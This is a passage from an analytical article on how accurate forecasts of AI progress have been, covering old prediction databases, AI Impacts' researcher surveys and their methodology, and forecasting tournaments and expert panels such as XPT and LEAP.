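Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular claim that people expect AI to arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the claim. Some predictions would fall within that ten-year window by chance anyway.

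Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala took to identify experts recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction. The label "expert authority" seems to have meant an expert's unexplained opinion, or a non-expert's reliance on experts, so an expert who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and four other people were counted as both experts and non-experts, and the 62 people counted as experts included the journalist who wrote the *Life* article. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction.

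Armstrong then counted again, separating people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". We still can't tell from the new count whether experts are more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon.

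The original paper also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found the same cluster. No prediction of human-level AI had come true by 2012, so the failures were those whose dates had passed. The similarity suggests that people in different decades habitually placed human-level AI the same number of years ahead, but it doesn't show that the later predictions are wrong. A 2012 prediction of "in 16 to 25 years" meant 2028 to 2037, a range that includes the Metaculus median for general AI, November 2030.

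Muehlhauser doubts that the sample represents expert opinion. In an edited version with 65 predictions, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Singularity Institute assembled the collection, and one of the institute's founders belonged to that group of futurists. A search by people from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different predictions. The counting method adds to the problem, because Michie's poll of 67 scientists counts as one prediction, the same as one person's guess.

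### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Forecasts of other technologies give a fairer test because many of the predicted events have happened, so a forecast can turn out too late as well as too early. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computers and communication had. If "very likely" means about 85%, Kahn and Wiener were close to calibrated on computers and communication but badly overconfident overall.

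*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts for an effect on accuracy. Only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter spans and when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods. Expert judgment was best for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. The forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so the early AI predictions don't seem to reflect a general tendency to expect technology too soon. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the data did not show why.

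Forecasts made decades ahead are sometimes accurate. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti assessed forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high", though they published this assessment two years before 2020.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), Muehlhauser is sceptical of how much anyone can learn from studies of old forecasts, partly because many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and was slightly too high. But a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 might be true or false depending on whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, and there is seldom a simple rule to compare their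 forecasts with. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random baseline that Fye and colleagues used, and he found no large study that avoided all these problems.

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked them how likely various borders were to change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023), measured how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

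| Question | Forecasters | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The Brier scores show the same pattern. Error grew by about 0.002 for each extra year on the nuclear questions and by 0.005 on borders, which adds up to 0.04 and 0.10 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons and none on borders. Tetlock and colleagues think this is because a country needs certain known things to build a bomb, such as the technology and a political motive, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

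These numbers are encouraging, but they are based on 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The specialists gave Iran an average chance of 52% over 25 years, and they would have looked worse if Iran had built a bomb and led its neighbours to do the same. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". AI changes quickly, and no one had ever built a human-level system that forecasters could study to learn what building one requires. Long-range AI forecasts are therefore probably less accurate than the nuclear ones, although we can't tell from the study by how much.

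### Judgement and measurement

Armstrong and Sotala give a more general reason to expect AI experts to predict dates poorly. People develop good judgement when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts AGI in twenty years usually gets no such feedback, and many of the predictions in the collection rested on little more than the predictor's feelings.

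A few predictions rested on measurements. The three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if AI needs only more of the same work. They argue that people can often predict the results of such "grind" quite well, but can't predict new insights. A forecaster could correctly predict the speed of computers in 2010 without knowing whether anyone would be able to program them to think.

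The failed forecasts up to 2015 relied mostly on intuition, so they are a good reason to distrust a researcher who names a year without explaining it. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts that extrapolate from measured abilities of AI systems, or about detailed models such as the one Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, because early forecasters had almost no such measurements or models.

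## Surveys of AI researchers

Collections of old predictions mostly contain the views of people who chose to publish a date. Surveys also include researchers who would never have published one, and all of them answer the same questions. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace has led its four surveys of people who publish research on AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

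### The four surveys

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 replied in 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors and offered each $50 to take part, because people in a small pilot had been much more likely to reply when offered money.

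AI Impacts sent out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

The table shows the dates by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and of full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

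| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, also found no significant change in when they expected human-level AI. But in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months. The wider range of conferences in the 2023 survey doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the whole group.

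Respondents' forecasts for concrete tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven of the 32 moved later. The changes were small partly because most of the tasks were expected within ten years, which left their dates less room to move. Researchers' long-range forecasts may also depend more on the general mood than their short-range ones do.

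All three revisions since 2016 have brought HLMI closer. If forecasters made full use of their evidence, the direction of their next revision would be unpredictable, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, since that would happen one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way. The FAOL date also moved later before it moved earlier. If the HLMI run isn't chance, researchers have been slow to take in the evidence, and their 2042 date for HLMI is probably too late as well. The answers behind that date were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

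Respondents' views about what would follow HLMI have been much steadier. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that this would happen within thirty years.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three answers about a milestone. Half of them say how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a mistake from 2016 that AI Impacts has kept so that the surveys stay comparable. Grace and colleagues turn these answers into a single forecast in three steps:

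1. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year. The curves belong to a family called the gamma distribution and have two adjustable numbers.
2. For each year, they average the probabilities of all the respondents.
3. They read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve closely fits answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. It fits some other answers badly, because it has only two adjustable numbers, which can match any two points but not always a third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

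How the individual forecasts are combined matters much more. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 98% for some year. Their average is 39%, but their median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

Averaging years instead of probabilities would not give a useful forecast. Some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, so the average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. This method combines forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, while an ordinary average gives about 5%. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0%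 can reduce the group's forecast to 0%.

He instead took the median probability for each year and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The table compares his result for the 2023 survey with the original method's result.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
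| Both together, middle probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. The date of 2843 results from averaging, because an average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents stay near zero. The narrow range in the last row also results partly from the method, since the middle answer ignores how far away the outlying answers are. He has "very low" confidence that taking the middle answer is an improvement, but he is surer that a summary should show how much researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of his pooled forecasts ran from 1% to 60%.

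He pooled the two questions because readers otherwise pick one. Of twenty works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. Pooling would prevent this, but the pooled date of 2073 isn't the answer to any question that AI Impacts asked, and it hides how far a change of wording moved the forecast.

### Why the wording changes the date

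Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet respondents in 2023 put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and respondents in 2024 put it 56 years after.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, but they suggest several reasons. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science will continue without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that machines will be among the last to take over. Thinking about hard cases may lead respondents to give a later date. They may also picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Finally, they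 may overlook the instruction to ignore adoption, which Sarma and colleagues also overlooked.

Fear of disruption seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because respondents would have to think a long interruption to science very likely. The hard cases are a more promising explanation. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many were thinking of work whose difficulties they knew well. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about occupations before asking them about HLMI.

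Asking for a year or for a probability also changes the forecast. These were the middle answers in 2023:

| Question | Middle answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until HLMI has a 50% chance? | 20 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 50% |
| How many years until FAOL has a 50% chance? | 70 years |
| How likely is FAOL within 50 years? | 10% |

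AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to give either dates or probabilities, so the two groups should hold much the same views. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the group that gave dates and after 34 years in the group that gave probabilities. That gap is larger than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The question format doesn't explain the shift, however, because AI Impacts used the same mix of formats in both surveys, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

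Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. The answers may differ partly because being asked when a milestone will become 10%, 50% and 90% likely leads people to assume it will arrive. People asked for probabilities can write 0% three times, and at least 15% of them gave FAOL a 0% chance within fifty years. Most people probably also have no complete probability curve in mind, and make up an answer from the round numbers in the question.

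### How the 2016 milestones turned out

HLMI hasn't arrived, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts are old enough to score. Levermore (2023) scored them in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, published on AI Impacts' blog, though he worked for a different organisation, Rethink Priorities.

Levermore used only the answers from people who gave dates, and took the median date for each probability. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year. He wrote six and a half years after the survey, so he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a laboratory to publish the result. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast as 10%.

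By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the milestones, and it reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for giving every milestone a 50% chance. If they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first.

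A harder test is to compare the researchers with someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to happen but had no idea which. That person could have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22. The researchers did slightly better, but with only 32 tasks the difference could be luck.

Deciding which tasks had been completed also took judgement. Levermore's 90% range for the number completed was 7 to 15, and he noted that laboratories may have done some of them in secret. Only eight of the forecasts gave a chance of 50% or more, so he could say little about how accurate the researchers were when confident. He also warned that his rounding made the researchers look worse than they were, that he had written the post quickly, and that accuracy on near-term tasks may not carry over to HLMI. He concluded only that the results should make a sceptic trust the researchers' forecasts slightly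 more.

He made his count two weeks before GPT-4 was released. He already thought that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Other forecasts may turn out to be much too late. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

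Levermore also compared the two ways of asking on ten of the tasks. Asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two. The wording may therefore matter less when the task is concrete, which would be another reason to trust these forecasts more than those for HLMI.

### Who replies

Most researchers AI Impacts contacts do not respond to its surveys. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that people unworried about AI had ignored the survey and would have answered differently.

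Grace answered this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know that the survey would ask about human extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few left when they found out. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability given for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, both among respondents who had barely thought about the subject and among everyone else.

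This is a strong reply about extinction. There is less evidence about dates, but some of it suggests that a fuller sample would give earlier dates for HLMI. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents.

Grace also argues that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys suggested that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would get a response rate of about 10%, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. This is a fair defence of AI Impacts' methods, but a low response rate can bias the answers even if it is normal.

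Payments and reminders also can't reach people who are not on the list. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names. These researchers often see new systems first, so having too few of them matters more for forecasts than it would for a survey of, say, working conditions.

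### Expertise and inconsistency

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and add that their answers differ so widely that most must be far from the truth. Among respondents who gave dates in 2023, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 7 and 50 years away. Many seem unaware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how much their view about when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much".

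Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be good. This is true when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel out, but not when they all overlook the same thing. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same products launched, and their combined forecast jumped by thirteen years in little more than a year. Comparing them with people who have a proven forecasting record would help, and the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 makes this possible.

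The inconsistency between versions of a question is harder to address. In the FAQ, Grace lists it first among the surveys' serious weaknesses. AI Impacts deals with it by asking in several ways and giving equal weight to the version that asks for years and the version that asks for probabilities. This stops a single wording from deciding the result. But if one version produces much better forecasts, combining them loses some of that accuracy, and nobody can yet tell which version that would be.

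Grace argues more broadly that governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She asks readers to treat the dates as rough estimates. She also points out that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which the surveys refute even if their forecasts are poor. In 2024 the median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power rose to 10%. That is good evidence of what researchers believe, but not of whether they are right.

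### What a survey median measures

The 2047 date for HLMI is the year in which the average of all the researchers' fitted curves reaches 50%, not the median researcher's answer. The average counts two groups equally, who were asked different questions in 2023. Among those asked for a date, the median answer was 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for probabilities gave a median answer of 50% for HLMI within 40 years, or by 2063.

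A survey median therefore summarises the opinions of researchers who publish at certain conferences, and who reply, about one wording of a question at one time. The surveys do this fairly well, and they are especially useful for tracking changes in opinion because AI Impacts keeps the questions nearly identical. Forecasts for concrete tasks a few years ahead have a modest record of success, but those for HLMI and FAOL have no track record. The effects of wording also suggest that many respondents have no settled view on HLMI and FAOL.

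The forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2027 figure may matter more to someone deciding on precautions.

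## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments can test whether people with a proven forecasting record predict AI progress better than AI researchers do. Participants all predict the same events, and the organisers score the answers once they know the outcomes, often awarding prizes for accuracy. In panels, the same people answer new questions each month. Most of the resolved questions were about events within a few years, so the results concern benchmark scores, company revenue and similar measures, not AGI.

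### The early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters through Hypermind to predict AI progress on four benchmarks. AI systems scored 6.9% at the time on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought plausible. Progress was slower than they expected on another of the benchmarks, which tested whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

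The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the MATH forecast look much better. But the timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid a group with a good track record about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and it gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score above 50% even by then. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd both gave ranges for June 2023, a year later, that included the actual MATH and MMLU results, although Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low.

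Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger tournament from Metaculus in 2019, with 111 questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. The crowd scored 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the permitted range earns zero.

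Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work, despite the prize money. He also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress at all, such as a set based on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead, but the difference in time span is too small to show much about the accuracy of forecasts for 2040.

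### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the others were experts on the threats. The tournament had four stages of discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

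By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

| Benchmark | Content | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
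| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same was true of their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave each of the three results in the table between two and three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But all three scores rose largely because language models improved quickly, so the evidence is closer to one success for the experts than to three.

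The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may generally overestimate progress in the technology they study. If so, the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to speed up.

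Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have fallen around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules' success therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI progress. A new benchmark may have only one or two past scores, which are too few to establish a trend.

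The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the middle of the field and the top sixth. The study found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. The median of a group is usually a better choice than the forecast of a single respected forecaster.

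### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute had hoped to use people's accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. AI experts thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. If the most accurate people in both groups had leaned towards one group's estimate, that would have been a reason to prefer that estimate.

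The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts' better forecasts of language-model progress are therefore weak support for their higher estimate of extinction risk.

A real connection could still exist, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and many of them had nothing to do with AI. People can also agree about next year's AI systems and disagree about what those systems will lead to. One forecaster may doubt that AGI is near because they expect AI to improve slowly. Another may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still doubt that AGI is near because they think the scores have little to do with it. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would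 test the first forecaster's reason for doubt but not the second's.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, both groups will have done badly, with Brier scores of 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts (lower is better). If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, so the result will barely distinguish the two groups, even though the experts gave nine times the probability that the superforecasters did.

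### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The superforecasters in the XPT mostly expected AI to change slowly. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest gathered forecasts from 421 people whose views were very different from the superforecasters'. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

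Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the survey together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, soon updated to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
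| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate, and the forecast for a mathematics benchmark was almost exactly right. That judgement is a little generous, because it is easy to get close to a score that has already passed 70%. A fairer test is whether forecasters predicted the size of the gain. They did on RE-Bench, but on Cybench they expected a gain of 27 points and AI gained 47, and on SWE-bench Verified they expected about 16 points beyond the updated score and AI gained nine. Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% on OSWorld and later raised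 it to 72.6%, which made the forecast look worse. The benchmark's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't fully comparable.

Among the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, several thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks. Others said only that the tasks were hard and didn't consider how fast scores had been rising. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasoned that companies were working hard to improve their scores and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI finds those arguments sensible and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%.

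Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On most benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, but on revenue only 58% did. The average over the survey's seven numerical questions was 77%. This is far weaker evidence of good calibration than one might expect from hundreds of ranges, because everyone was predicting the same seven outcomes.

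#### Risk levels at OpenAI

The survey also included a question on whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. Under its 2023 framework, the company rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
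| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge skill. The clearest forecasting error was on weapons. Many respondents correctly doubted that models would help experts invent new kinds of threat, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition. The outcomes of these questions also depend partly on OpenAI's decisions, since it sets the ratings and can drop a category.

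#### Revenue and public concern

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Respondents had to forecast annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Some may have thought the question meant total revenue for 2025, which would have been lower, but few of those who explained their answers seem to have made that mistake.

A bigger problem was that the survey's starting figure was outdated. It gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error, and the rest is because revenue grew faster than even this group expected.

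Public concern about AI rose much less than the forecasters expected. Some thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading political issue within the year. Forecasters who follow a technology closely may overestimate how much other people think about it.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the XPT, near-term results were little help in choosing between long-term views.

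### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year project that asks the same people questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, and its first three rounds. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

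The institute chose experts whom governments would probably consult. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel includes some of the researchers whom the AI Impacts surveys tend to miss. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each round and explained their forecasts in writing, which suggests they thought more about their answers than typical survey respondents do.

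In the first rounds, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity. Experts disagreed widely. About half of the total variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half came from the uncertainty each person expressed. The type of expertise made little difference. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not clearly more optimistic than people in policy.

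Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts too, but where they differed, they usually expected less progress. Driverless cars will provide a good test of which group is more accurate. They made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert predicted 20% for 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 8%.

#### A corrected result

The panel's experts estimated what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper misleadingly reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

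Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks a fifth of the panel will call it rapid. She should answer 20%. Another expert might give the same answer because she thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid. Readers can't tell from this answer alone how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is.

After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording later in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Quoting the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress repeats the original mistake.

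#### The forecast for AGI

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panel members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

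The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, so someone who held exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50% in about 2057.

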